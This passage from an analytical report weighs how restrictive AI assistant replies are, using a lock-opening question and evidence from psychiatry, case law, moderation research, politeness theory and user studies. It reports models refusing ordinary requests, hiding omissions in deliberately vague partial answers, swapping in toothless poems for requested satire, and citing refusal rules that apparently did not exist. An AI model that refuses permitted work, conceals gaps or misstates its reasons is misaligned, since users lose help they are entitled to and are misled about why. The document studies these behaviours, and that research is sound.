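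Researchers in psychiatry have instead asked people with experience of coercive measures which they would prefer. When a patient on a closed ward becomes violent, staff may lock them alone in a room (seclusion), strap them to a bed (mechanical restraint) or give them a drug against their will (forced medication). *Patients' Preference and Experiences of Forced Medication and Seclusion* (Georgieva, Mulder and Wierdsma, 2012) surveyed 161 adults who were about to leave closed wards. Most said they would prefer medication in a future emergency.

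But patients' preferences differed, depending mainly on their past experience of coercion. Patients with no such experience favoured medication, as did those who had experienced both medication and seclusion. Those who had experienced only seclusion preferred it, provided they approved of how long it had lasted. Georgieva and colleagues concluded that patients' preferences couldn't support a uniform international practice and that staff should consider each patient's choice.

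Patients who gave different answers may still have agreed about restrictiveness, since someone might think an injection more intrusive than a locked room and still prefer it because it works faster. The condition about duration is more informative, because if a patient prefers a short seclusion to an injection but an injection to a long seclusion, "seclusion" has no fixed place in that patient's ranking. "Caveat" and "lecture" probably have no fixed place in a ranking of AI responses either, since each can range from a sentence to a page.

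Bergk, Flammer and Steinert (2010) tried to measure the distress that coercive measures cause. Their *Coercion Experience Scale* is a questionnaire that lets researchers compare different coercive measures. They started with 44 questions, some about restrictions of human rights and others about sources of stress, and analysed the answers of 102 patients. They used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, and got six groups, which they named humiliation, physical adverse effects, separation, negative environment, fear and coercion.

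The analysis separated humiliation from coercion, which gives modest support to scoring the judgement in a lecture separately from the help that a refusal withholds. The researchers used a version of factor analysis that makes the groups statistically independent, so the result can't show that patients experienced them as independent. The six groups also accounted for only 54.5% of the variation in the answers. Being strapped to a bed is also very different from being lectured by a chatbot, so the finding may not carry over.

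The practice of asking people who have received the interventions being ranked, and recording which ones they received and how much, does seem to transfer to AI responses. Averaging over all the patients in Georgieva and colleagues' study would have put medication first and hidden the group who preferred seclusion.

### Whose burden a warning is

Courts have treated labels as milder than bans for decades. In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the European Court of Justice considered a German rule that fruit liqueurs must contain at least 25% alcohol, which kept a weaker French blackcurrant liqueur off the German market. Germany argued, among other things, that the rule protected consumers from unfair practices. The Court answered that a label giving the drink's origin and alcohol content would be enough. As in the German case about imitation chocolate, the Court wanted to reduce the burden on trade.

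In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the US Supreme Court reasoned that requiring an advertiser to add facts interferes with him much less than banning the advertisement. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require that information, partly because the lawyer had little constitutional interest in leaving it out. A disclosure rule could still fail if it was unjustified or "unduly burdensome", because it might discourage people from advertising.

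The Court also declined to consider whether a milder disclosure would have worked, partly because disclosure was already less restrictive than a ban. That approach may be sensible for judges reviewing legislation, but it would rank AI replies poorly because it treats every warning as mild enough without comparing warnings with each other.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) comes closer to such a comparison. California required unlicensed pregnancy centres to state on site and in their advertisements that they were not licensed medical facilities. The notice was 29 words long, and in some counties it had to appear in as many as 13 languages. The Supreme Court noted that even a billboard reading only "Choose Life" would have to include the full notice in every required language. It found that the notice would drown out the centre's own message and was unduly burdensome.

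In these cases, the courts weighed a label's effect on the seller or speaker, and nobody counted the time the audience spent reading it. The cases show that a warning is usually milder than a ban for the person who has to give it, which leaves open whether a caveat is milder than a refusal for the person who has to read it.

The argument about drowning out does carry over, because a reader can lose the message as easily as a speaker can. A 29-word notice overwhelms a two-word billboard but would hardly be noticed in a long contract. One sentence about the landlord barely affects a page of instructions for opening a lock, while three paragraphs on burglary could make the instructions hard to find. A caveat's length should therefore be measured against the length of the answer as well as in seconds.

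### Remedies between keeping and removing a post

In *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021), the American law professor Eric Goldman argues that the traditional choice for online platforms, to remove a rule-breaking post or leave it up, is far too narrow. He lists dozens of other measures that platforms have used. Some affect the content, such as a warning label, and some affect the account, such as a suspension. Others make a post harder to find or cut off its author's earnings. A mixed group includes educating users and giving them formal warnings, or strikes.

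Goldman's groups are not ordered by severity. Whether losing a month's advertising income is worse for a video maker than having one video deleted depends on the income and the video. A measure that stops short of removal can also be worse for the author than removal. If a platform secretly hides a post from everyone else, its author may go on writing for an audience that isn't there, while an author who gets a removal notice at least knows what happened. The undisclosed partial answer to the lock question has the same problem, because the user gets a list of tools without being told that the instructions are missing.

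Goldman argues that platforms choosing among the measures should consider how serious the violation is, how confident they are that it happened, whether they can apply a remedy consistently to huge numbers of posts, and how the remedy affects other users. These considerations can conflict, and he offers no formula for weighing them.

A platform can read the post it is judging, but an assistant asked about a lock has to guess what the user will do with the answer. Most of the people it suspects may be innocent. Because innocent users will receive many of the refusals, it is more important for an assistant to know which refusals are milder.

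### From policies to single replies

Most of these rankings deal with measures that people can't escape, such as isolation for a patient or a tobacco tax that applies in every shop. A refusal removes one source of help but usually leaves the option open, because the user can search the web or ask another assistant. A single reply therefore rarely comes close to the top rung of the Council's ladder. The rule that a more restrictive measure needs a stronger justification still makes sense, and a refusal is more serious when the user has nowhere else to ask.

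An assistant also has less need than a government for a single ranking that suits everyone. A cigarette tax applies to every smoker, including those who would have preferred a ban on advertising. An assistant can vary its replies by user, and a user who hates disclaimers can say so. Georgieva and colleagues' advice to consider each patient's choice is easier to follow in a conversation than on a ward. A developer still needs a default for users who haven't stated a preference.

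Upshur's rule of trying milder measures first applies only partly to AI assistants. A city can start with an information campaign and turn to restrictions if drinking keeps rising, and a platform can give an author a strike before suspending the account. But an assistant that explains how to pick a lock can't take the explanation back if a burglary follows.

The assistant can, however, start with the stricter reply and relax it. If it says it can't help because it can't tell whether the lock is the user's, the user can answer that it is their own front door and perhaps get the instructions a few seconds later. If it says only "I can't help with that", the user doesn't learn what to clarify.

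## Choosing what to count as restrictive

A ranking of AI replies needs a defined measure, which the Nuffield Council's ladder lacked. Six dimensions seem to cover most of what a reply can take from a user or impose on them: help withheld, concealment, lack of recourse, demands on attention, judgement and steering. The nine replies to the lock question include pairs that isolate most of these dimensions fairly well.

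### Help withheld

Help withheld is the share of the requested help that the reply leaves out. To score it, a coder lists what the user asked for and checks which items the reply delivers. Someone who asks how to open a lock needs the tools and the steps. The full answer gives both, and the disclosed partial answer gives only the tools, so these two replies differ mainly on help withheld.

The coder then has to decide whether every item counts equally. Philosophers face the same problem when they measure freedom. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, the political philosopher Ian Carter (2021) describes a person's overall freedom as an aggregate of the specific things they are free to do, and argues that its size shouldn't depend on how valuable those things are. He reasons that we value freedom partly for its own sake, so we need to know how much of it we have, and a measure that scores valuable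 options higher measures their value instead. Matthew Kramer prefers a compromise that multiplies the physical extent of the available actions by factors for their value. Carter thinks these multipliers still confuse how much freedom a person has with how valuable their options are.

A coder following Carter's approach would count the missing items and ignore their importance. That seems wrong for AI replies, because a user who asks how to open a lock wants information they can use, and a list of tools is little use without the steps. Carter accepts that measures based on value are useful, as long as nobody mistakes them for measures of how much freedom people have. So the coder can consider how much the user needs each missing item.

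Carter's objection to moralised definitions of freedom applies better here. If freedom means that nobody violates your property rights, you can't defend property rights by saying that they make people freer, because the definition already includes them. Similarly, if "restrictive" meant "withholding help that the user deserved", a developer could call a refusal unrestrictive whenever it considered the refusal justified. A refusal withholds the steps from a burglar just as it does from the owner of the house, whether or not it is justified in either case.

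### Concealment

Concealment is how far a reply hides that something is missing. A user who can't tell that something is missing may not know to look elsewhere. The disclosed and undisclosed partial answers both list the tools, but only the disclosed one adds "I've left out how to use them." Without that sentence, someone might buy the tools before realizing they don't know how to use them.

A coder can measure concealment by comparing what a reply contains with what it appears to contain. The coder needs a complete answer from another source to do this, because someone who knows nothing about locks, for example, may not notice that a reply about them leaves out a step.

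An assistant can also conceal a refusal by giving the user something other than what they asked for. When the Oversight Board asked models for satirical poems about political leaders, some wrote poems that didn't criticise the leader at all. The Board counted these as refusals. A user who knew the leader would probably notice the missing satire, but a substitution would be much harder to spot in an unfamiliar subject.

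### Lack of recourse

Lack of recourse is how little the reply helps the user understand, correct or contest the decision. The bare refusal and the explained refusal differ mainly on this dimension, since only the explained one tells the user what to clarify. A coder can check a transcript for whether the assistant gives a reason, whether the reason is specific, and whether the user could act on it.

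The reason a model gives for refusing helps only if it is true, and it often seems not to be. In the Oversight Board's study, Claude Sonnet 4 refused four out of five requests for a protest flyer about President Erdoğan of Turkey. It said at one point that it couldn't target world leaders, including "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro cited a similar rule when it refused to criticise Xi Jinping, but it also wrote every flyer about Trump and the King. With only five attempts per leader, one such contrast could be luck, but eight of the ten models sometimes said they couldn't produce material targeting particular leaders and produced it at other times.

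The Board concluded that the reasons models give don't reliably explain their behaviour, even though models often state them as fact. A user who believed Claude Sonnet 4 would have concluded that it wouldn't write a flyer about any leader, and might have blamed a policy that, as far as the Board could tell, didn't exist. A false reason can therefore leave the user with less recourse than a refusal with no reason, because it misleads them about the cause. The Board tested the underlying models rather than the chatbots that companies build on them, so ordinary users may see different explanations.

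Recourse therefore can't be fully scored from a single transcript. The Board found the inconsistency by changing only the leader in the request. For the lock question, a tester could reply to the explained refusal with "It's my own front door" and see whether the assistant gives the steps. If it still refuses, the reason it gave was incomplete.

The Board wants companies to tell users when the law, company policy or government pressure has affected a reply, and to identify the restriction. In 2024, Meta adopted a similar recommendation for deleted posts. Companies could base these notices on their records of what they restrict, which would make the notices more trustworthy than a model's description of itself.

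### Attention cost

Attention burden is the time and effort the user spends on text they didn't ask for. The full answer and the full answer with a caveat differ mainly in this. The caveat about the landlord is 17 words long and takes about four seconds to read.

Miller and Ott point out in *Politeness and Etiquette Modeling* that virtually every interaction imposes on the hearer, who must at least shift attention to the speaker. A full answer also takes time to read, but the user asked for it, so a coder should count only the text that goes beyond it.

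### Judgement and steering

Judgement is how far a reply portrays the user as ignorant, suspect or immoral. The caveat and the lecture both come after a full answer, and the lecture is only ten words longer, so they differ mainly on judgement. A coder scores judgement by looking for sentences that evaluate the request or the person who made it.

Steering is how far a reply pushes the user towards a goal other than their own. When Claude Opus 4 refused to write a flyer against the Chinese government, it offered to discuss political expression "in an educational context instead", which is probably not what someone planning a protest wanted. A coder can look for unrequested suggestions and for words such as "should" and "instead".

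None of the nine replies to the lock question steers the user much. The redirection and the bare refusal come closest to showing a difference in steering, since only the redirection mentions a locksmith. Rewording the redirection as "The responsible thing would be to call a locksmith" would make the difference clearer.

Both dimensions have a basis in the linguistics of politeness. In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) divide face, or self-image, into positive face, the wish for approval, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. Criticism threatens positive face, which corresponds to judgement. Advice, reminders and warnings threaten negative face by pressing the hearer to do something or refrain from it, which corresponds to steering. Negative face also includes the wish not to be distracted, so it covers attention cost.

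This helps explain why even a polite caveat can annoy people. "Check with your landlord first" tells the user what to do, even though it doesn't criticise them. The distinction also matters to developers, because the two problems need different changes. A user who feels insulted would be happier without the remark about decent people, while one who feels pushed around might accept "A locksmith could also do this" in place of "You should call a locksmith."

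Brown and Levinson estimate how threatening an act $x$ is by adding three terms:

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

Here $D$ is the social distance between the speaker $S$ and the hearer $H$, $P$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R_x$ is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act to be. $D$ and $P$ are hard to estimate for an assistant and a user, but they are the same for all nine replies because the user is the same, so only $R_x$ can change the order.

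The reference to culture complicates matters. eLanguages' *Social Interaction and Face* explains that Brown and Levinson believe the details of face vary between cultures but every culture's politeness is based on it. In *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, Dimitrova-Galaczi describes a constant tension between seeing politeness as universal and seeing it as specific to each language. She also separates everyday ideas of politeness from the technical concept, and blames much of the confusion in the field on researchers who mix them up. A coder who marks a sentence as disapproving is applying the technical concept, and users may not find the sentence rude. It is also unclear whether disapproval from a machine affects people as much as disapproval from a person.

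### Light, moderate and serious

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy grades interference with a right as light, moderate or serious. In his standard example, a duty to print health warnings on tobacco products interferes lightly with the manufacturers' freedom to trade, a ban on cigarette machines interferes moderately, and a total ban on tobacco interferes seriously.

The same grades can be used for replies. Alexy (2003), in *Balancing and Subsumption*, argues that before judges can balance two conflicting norms, they must establish that each applies to the case. Similarly, a coder should first decide whether a reply restricts the user on a given dimension at all, and only then how badly. If it doesn't, the score is "none". The other grades could look like this:

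| Dimension | Light | Moderate | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help withheld | A minor part is missing | The reply gets the user only part of the way | The reply gives nothing the user can use |
| Concealment | The reply says that something is missing, but not what | The reply only hints at a gap, for example with the word "overview" | The reply passes for a full answer |
| Lack of recourse | The reason is specific, but the user can't act on it | The reason is vague, or the reply says only what is missing | The reply gives no reason, or a false one |
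| Attention cost | A sentence or two | A paragraph | The user has to hunt for the answer |
| Judgement | The reply hints that the user may mean harm | The reply calls the request wrong | The reply calls the user ignorant or immoral |
| Steering | The reply recommends another goal | The reply argues for that goal | The reply makes help depend on that goal, or serves it instead |

The explained refusal to the lock question scores "none" for judgement because "I can't tell whether the lock is yours" describes what the assistant knows, not the user's character. Some users will still hear an accusation in it, so this score is among those that most need checking with real people.

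Coarse grades have an advantage over exact measurements because they can ignore a short disclosure. The disclosure in the disclosed partial answer adds seven words. If a coder counted every word, that answer would be worse than the undisclosed one on attention cost and better on concealment, so neither would dominate the other. An assistant can't admit to a gap without using words, so it would be perverse to count those words against it. A coder should therefore ignore one sentence that says what is missing, why it is missing or what other help is available. Anything longer counts as attention cost.

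Grades can be ordinal, meaning they only put cases in order, or cardinal, meaning they also measure how far apart the cases are. Alexy assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 4 to his grades, which makes a serious interference four times as weighty as a light one. One point in dispute in *On Apples and Oranges*, a reply to Niels Petersen's article on balancing, is whether the scale is closer to ordinal or cardinal. Dominance needs only ordinal grades, because it depends on whether one reply's grade is higher than another's on the same dimension. Replacing 1, 2 and 4 with 1, 10 and 100 wouldn't change which replies dominate which.

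Dominance also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a serious demand on attention is as bad as a serious judgement. Courts do have to compare different principles when they balance them, and Ríos Carrillo's *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity* examines the objection that some principles can't be compared.

### Whether a lecture restricts anyone

All of this assumes that a lecture restricts the user. On the narrow view, only withholding help is restrictive, and a lecture after a full answer is merely rude. On the broad view, burdening, insulting or deceiving the user is also restrictive because it interferes with them.

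Philosophers disagree about freedom in much the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains, some believe that a constraint must make an action impossible, while others think it is enough to make the action harder or more burdensome. Hillel Steiner holds a very strict version of the first position. When a robber says "Your money or your life!", the victim can still refuse, so on Steiner's account the threat doesn't make the victim unfree to keep the money, and only carrying it out would take away any freedom.

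The best argument for the narrow view is that it keeps the user's feelings out of the measure. If freedom depended on what people want, they could become freer by wanting less, and a contented slave would count as free. Similarly, if restrictiveness depended on how users feel, refusals would become less restrictive as a user got used to them, and a mild caveat would become more restrictive if a user resented it. On the narrow view, a coder only needs to check what the assistant delivered.

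Under a strict version of the narrow view, refusals don't count as restrictive either. A refusal leaves the user other sources, so it makes the steps harder to get but not impossible. It is also an omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone trapped indoors by snow while a person outside, who could easily clear it, does nothing. Steiner is among those who say that this failure to help does not make the person inside unfree. By that standard, no AI reply restricts anyone, so replies can't be ranked by restrictiveness.

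A defender of the narrow view could answer that we should measure whether the user can get the steps from this assistant in this reply, which a refusal rules out. But then it is hard to justify not counting a lecture as restrictive too. Carter faced a similar problem with laws that punish people without physically stopping them. A driver facing a parking fine can still park, but can't park and also keep the money, so the driver has fewer combinations of actions to choose from. Similarly, a user who gets a full answer with a lecture can't have the steps without the lecture, which is the same kind of loss, though it may be small.

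The undisclosed partial answer is the strongest case for the broad view. A user who thinks they have the whole answer stops looking, so the deception can keep them from the missing steps more effectively than an open refusal, after which they would know to look elsewhere. Insults might have a similar effect over time, if people who expect a lecture decide not to ask. It is harder to say whether an insult that deters nobody is restrictive. Some philosophers think it matters how other people treat us even when their interference doesn't prevent us from doing anything, because leaving people alone is part of respecting them. If they are right, an assistant can perhaps fail to respect a user without blocking anything.

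The obvious objection to the broad view is that it sets no limit on what counts as restrictive. If every unpleasant feature of a reply is a restriction, then dull prose and spelling mistakes are restrictive too, and "restrictive" just means "bad". Carter agrees with Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka that measuring people's freedom by the value of their options creates a similar problem, because talk of freedom then adds nothing to talk of value.

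The broad view can avoid this by counting only what an assistant leaves out or adds because it is holding back. That includes a lecture about burglary but not a spelling mistake. With that limit, the broad view seems better for ranking replies, because the narrow view can't explain why a refusal counts as restrictive but an undisclosed gap doesn't count as more restrictive.

People who disagree about what counts as restrictive can still use the same scores if the coder keeps the six dimensions separate. Someone who holds the narrow view can look only at help withheld and get a total order, but a crude one. The first three replies to the lock question tie because they all give every step, and the order leaves out both the complaint about lectures and the difference between disclosed and undisclosed partial answers. Whether a single scale exists therefore depends partly on what people agree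 to count.

### Skipping the lecture

Skipping a long caveat takes less attention than reading it, but users still have to read some of it before they know they can skip it. They may also worry about missing a step. Skipping is even harder if the assistant reads its answers aloud.

Being able to skip text helps much less with the other dimensions. A user who stops reading at "Decent people don't look for ways past other people's locks" has already been insulted. Users can't skip an undisclosed gap, because no text marks it, and skipping a refusal still leaves them without the steps.

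The argument that users can skip a warning also undermines the case for including it, because a warning can only help people who read it. If most users skip it, it burdens them little but also does them little good. If most read it, the option to skip hasn't reduced the burden. A developer can't assume that users will skip the warning when estimating its burden and then assume they will read it when estimating its benefit.

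A paragraph that users can skip may deserve a lower grade for how much attention it takes, but it could still be restrictive.

### What the list counts twice and what it leaves out

The redirection to a locksmith could easily distort the scores. If help withheld covers only the steps for opening the lock, the redirection and the bare refusal withhold the same amount. If the coder then counts the locksmith as steering, the redirection ranks as more restrictive than a reply that offers nothing, which would be absurd for someone locked out of their own home. A coder could also make the opposite mistake and lower the redirection's scores for both help withheld and steering because a locksmith can open the door.

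The simplest solution is to count an offer's usefulness only under help withheld, and to count only pressure as steering. "I can help you find a locksmith" then involves no steering, while "The responsible thing would be to call a locksmith" does. Redirecting the user to a locksmith withholds a moderate amount of help if they are locked out, but as much as a bare refusal if they are a hobbyist who wanted to learn to pick locks.

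Concealment and lack of recourse overlap too, because nobody can contest an omission they don't know about. An undisclosed partial answer therefore gets a bad score on both. This does no harm to a ranking by dominance. Suppose that a seventh dimension can be worked out from the other six, and never falls when one of them rises:

$$a_7 = f(a_1, \dots, a_6)$$

If reply $a$ is no more restrictive than reply $b$ on the first six dimensions, it can't be more restrictive on the seventh, so adding the seventh doesn't change the order of any pair. Overlap is a problem only when someone adds up the scores, because that counts the same burden twice.

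The list also omits what recourse demands of the user. To overcome the explained refusal, users have to tell the assistant something about themselves, which is trivial for a question about a front door but less so for one about drugs or sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view that people who can get what they want only by "bowing and scraping to their masters" are less free than people who can get it unconditionally. A coder should record what the user has to reveal or justify, and treat recourse as weaker when that burden is high.

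Scores for single replies also leave out what happens later in the conversation. After refusing to explain how to pick the lock, an assistant might refuse to explain how a deadbolt works, or add a reminder about burglary to its next ten answers. One reminder takes little attention, but ten could be quite irritating. Duration mattered to the psychiatric patients who had experienced seclusion, and it probably matters here too. A coder can account for it without adding another dimension by scoring the next few replies in the same way and reporting how long each restriction lasts.

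The last gap is whether the user can turn a restriction off. Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition of political philosophy think that people are unfree if they are subject to someone's arbitrary power, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. They also think that interference doesn't make people unfree if it has to follow those people's stated interests. On this account, a caveat that users can turn off restricts them less than an identical one they can't, even if they leave it on.

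A caveat that the user can turn off would look the same in a transcript as one they can't. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask the assistant to stop adding warnings and see whether it does. The result belongs under lack of recourse, because turning off a caveat is a way of correcting the decision to add it. But a user who doesn't know they can turn it off has little more recourse than one who can't.

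## Measuring the cost of refusals, redirections and partial answers

A transcript can show what a reply withholds but not how much the user minds. To find that out, researchers have asked people to rate replies or choose between them, and have checked chat logs to see whether users leave after a refusal.

### How 480 people rated five kinds of reply

Zheng and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to ranking the replies to the lock question. They showed 480 people in the United States full answers, partial answers, redirections, explained refusals and bare refusals.

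Each participant asked four chatbots two questions each. The researchers supplied the questions and a motive for asking. A participant who asked how vaccines work, for example, had to imagine being either a medical student with an assignment or someone writing a speech that falsely called vaccines harmful. Everyone played a benign user four times and a malicious user four times. In one group, the chatbots answered all the benign questions in full and used each of the other four types of reply once for the malicious questions. In the other group, they did the reverse. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance.

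Participants rated 3,840 replies, half of them full answers, on seven-point scales. The table gives the average rating for full answers and how much higher or lower the other replies were rated.

| Rating | Full answer | Bare refusal | Explained refusal | Redirection | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.38 | −3.68 | −3.08 | −2.79 | −1.42 |
| Ethical appropriateness | 5.96 | −2.36 | −1.45 | −1.71 | −0.62 |
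| Satisfaction | 5.52 | −3.45 | −2.68 | −2.74 | −1.41 |
| Willingness to use again | 5.49 | −2.98 | −2.19 | −2.25 | −1.21 |
| Transparency | 5.35 | −2.63 | −1.10 | −1.77 | −0.94 |
| Frustration | 2.30 | +2.85 | +2.31 | +2.27 | +1.11 |
| Disturbance | 1.88 | +1.58 | +1.20 | +1.10 | +0.26 |

A bare refusal scored 1.70 for helpfulness (5.38 − 3.68), close to the bottom of the scale, while a partial answer scored 3.96, almost exactly in the middle. Adding a reason to a refusal raised the score by 0.60 points. Going from a redirection to a partial answer raised it by more than twice as much, so participants seem to have cared most about getting at least some of what they asked for.

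The explained refusal and the redirection scored almost the same on satisfaction, willingness to use the chatbot again and frustration. The redirection did somewhat better on helpfulness, which makes sense because it offers something to use. The explained refusal did clearly better on transparency, as expected of a reply that gives a reason. An assistant could do both by saying that it can't tell whose lock it is and offering to find a locksmith. None of the five replies was designed to combine the two, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would bring both benefits.

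The sizes of these penalties would probably be different for riskier requests. Zheng and colleagues chose requests that look harmless, such as asking for classic jokes, the benefits of a balanced diet or ways to light a fire without matches. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a balanced diet seems broken and can't have a very convincing reason. People might mind a refusal less and get more from the explanation when they can see why an assistant would hesitate.

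### When people play a malicious user

Participants also preferred full answers when they were playing malicious users. Their ratings therefore measure how much they minded a refusal, which is what a ranking by restrictiveness needs, but not whether the refusal was justified.

Zheng and colleagues report that people in the malicious role reacted worse to refusals than people in the benign role. They base this on a regression on the type of reply, the motive, the interaction between the two, and whether the chatbot had treated the motive correctly. For helpfulness, the interaction coefficients for a malicious motive were −0.85 for a bare refusal, −0.76 for an explained refusal, −1.06 for a redirection and −1.32 for a partial answer. Each looks like an extra drop in helpfulness when the chatbot holds back from a malicious user.

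But the design of the experiment makes these numbers impossible to interpret separately. Let $R$ be 1 if the chatbot gave anything less than a full answer, $M$ be 1 if the motive was malicious, and $E$ be 1 if the chatbot treated the motive wrongly, by holding back from a benign user or fully answering a malicious one. Then

$$E = R + M - 2RM$$

A regression that contains $R$, $M$ and their interaction already contains $E$. If $E$ is added as a separate term, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the ratings equally well, and the published set is only one of them.

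The total for each combination of reply and motive doesn't have this problem, because every set of coefficients that fits gives the same total. Adding up the published coefficients, and assuming that the two groups of participants were equally large, gives these average ratings:

| Reply | Satisfaction, benign role | Satisfaction, malicious role | Transparency, benign role | Transparency, malicious role |
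|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Bare refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

The pattern for satisfaction is roughly the opposite of the reported one. People in the malicious role were more satisfied with a bare refusal than people in the benign role, perhaps because they could see why a chatbot would refuse them. The explained refusal and the redirection also rank in opposite order in the two roles, though the gaps are small. People in both roles were most satisfied with the full answer, followed by the partial answer.

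People in the malicious role even rated full answers as more ethically appropriate than explained refusals, at about 5.8 versus 4.8. The researchers had screened every reply for harmful content, which makes this result less alarming, since an accurate account of how vaccines work is little help to someone who wants to lie about them.

Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that participants stayed in their roles. Even those who did had little at stake, whereas someone actually locked out of their house might have to spend the night outside. Each exchange also ended after one reply, so participants who were told why the chatbot refused couldn't use that reason to correct its mistake.

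The experiment included no full answers with a caveat or a moral lecture, so it can't test the complaint that a lecture is worse than a short refusal. The experiment covers at most five of the nine replies to the lock question.

### When refusals are repeated

An explanation may also lose its value with repetition. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 replies each to factual questions. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw either two or four. In half of the groups that saw refusals, the assistant explained that it had found too little information or conflicting information.

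With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. People may have tired of the same two stock phrases, and reasons that fitted each question might have worked better. The assistant was also refusing because it lacked knowledge, and people may resent that more or less than a refusal on safety grounds. Still, the benefit of an explanation in a single exchange may not last through repeated refusals.

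### Votes and chat logs

Votes and chat logs record how people react to replies to their own requests, so no one has to role-play. On the website LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, gets replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Pasch (2025) found in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* that refusals on ethical grounds won far fewer of these votes than ordinary answers.

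*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses LMArena votes to estimate a discrete choice model. This type of model estimates how much people value the features of an option from the options they choose. The paper's model covers both the decision to make a risky request and the choice of a language model that might refuse it.

In one study, proprietary models gave better replies than open-source ones and had larger market shares, but refused more often. These refusals helped weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. If all models had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of proprietary models. This suggests that one company's refusals restrict users less as long as another company's model will still answer, and that a uniform policy could remove that alternative.

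A vote is a limited measure of restrictiveness because it depends on the reply shown next to the refusal. A refusal that loses to an excellent answer might have beaten a wrong one. A vote also reflects everything a user likes or dislikes about the two replies, and the losing reply may have been vague, long-winded or rude as well as restrictive.

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured the effect of a refusal by whether the user sends another message. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies, so comparing refused users with everyone else would be misleading. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and grant it another time. In one log, two users sent the model Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent speech by a gangster. One was refused and left, while the other got the speech and continued the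 conversation.

Kireyev used these accidents as a natural experiment, and adjusted statistically for the wording and riskiness of each request. If $T = 1$ means that the model refused, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ record whether the user would continue after a refusal and after an answer, he estimated

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1]$$

This is the average effect of a refusal on the users who got one. The adjustment changed the estimate a great deal for some models. Users refused by Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than other users, but only about 3 points of that difference remained after the adjustment.

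Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a set of logs. In seven of them, a refusal made users between 3 and 17 percentage points less likely to continue, and the other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. A refusal from GPT-4o made users 7.6 points less likely to continue in general traffic but only 2.9 points less likely in a sample chosen to include more risky requests, so the effect depends partly on who is asking.

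A refusal can hinder users even if they keep sending messages. In one sample of GPT-3.5 Turbo users, refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Blank messages, which make the model try again, made up 41% of all follow-ups. Of the follow-ups with text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. These users stayed because they were still trying to get what they had asked for, whereas someone who leaves after a full answer may already have what they needed.

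The logs also provide a little evidence about the wording of refusals. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the loss was 16.6 points for terse refusals and 9.6 for long ones. This fits the low ratings for bare refusals, but the model may have given short refusals to different kinds of requests, and Kireyev didn't try to separate the effect of refusing from the effect of how the model refused. He also warns that the adjustment could miss something that affects both refusals and departures, and that the logs come from sites popular with enthusiasts and testers.

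### Gaps that users can't see

The high ratings for partial answers in Zheng and colleagues' experiment are the hardest result to use in a ranking, because those answers were written to hide what they left out. The researchers told GPT-4o to write answers that looked cooperative but were deliberately vague or incomplete, and never to mention any limits. They gave it an example reply about some chemical processes, which says only that the processes involve several reactions at various temperatures and depend on the environment.

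Participants nevertheless rated the partial answers (4.41) about as transparent as the explained refusals (4.25). The question was how transparent the reply *seemed* in its decisions about what to disclose. A measure of actual openness would have scored the two very differently, because in an explained refusal the assistant admits that it is withholding something, while in a vague answer it hides this. Transparency ratings also correlated with satisfaction and helpfulness, so participants may partly have been giving higher ratings to replies they liked.

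Participants noticed to some extent that the partial answers were incomplete. When asked how far the chatbot had complied, they rated partial answers 1.34 points below full answers, compared with 4.18 points below for bare refusals. But unlike ordinary users, they also saw four full answers, so they could tell what a complete reply looked like. The vagueness of the partial answers was another clue. A reply that gave nine of the ten steps for opening a lock, each in precise detail, would be much harder to recognize as incomplete.

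Nahar and colleagues' participants were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with open refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A developer who ranked replies by satisfaction could therefore treat a misleading answer as less restrictive than an honest "I'm unable to answer that question."

Votes between two replies may be a slightly better guide to omissions, because the second reply can reveal what the first left out. Whether users stay in a conversation is probably a worse guide, since users won't leave over a gap they don't notice. All these methods measure only the restriction users notice, so they can't replace a coder who compares the reply with a complete answer.

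Nobody seems to have tested disclosed partial answers against undisclosed ones. The two partial answers to the lock question would suit this test. One group would see only the list of tools, and the other would also see "I've left out how to use them." Both groups would rate the reply and say whether they would look elsewhere. The researchers could then show everyone the missing steps and ask for a second rating. If the first group's ratings fell further than the second group's, the difference would estimate how much concealing the omission had inflated the first group's original ratings.

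Without such a test, the ratings for partial answers shouldn't be applied to partial answers that disclose what they leave out. Telling users about a gap makes a reply less restrictive, but it might well make them less satisfied because it draws attention to what they didn't get.

### How often models answer in part

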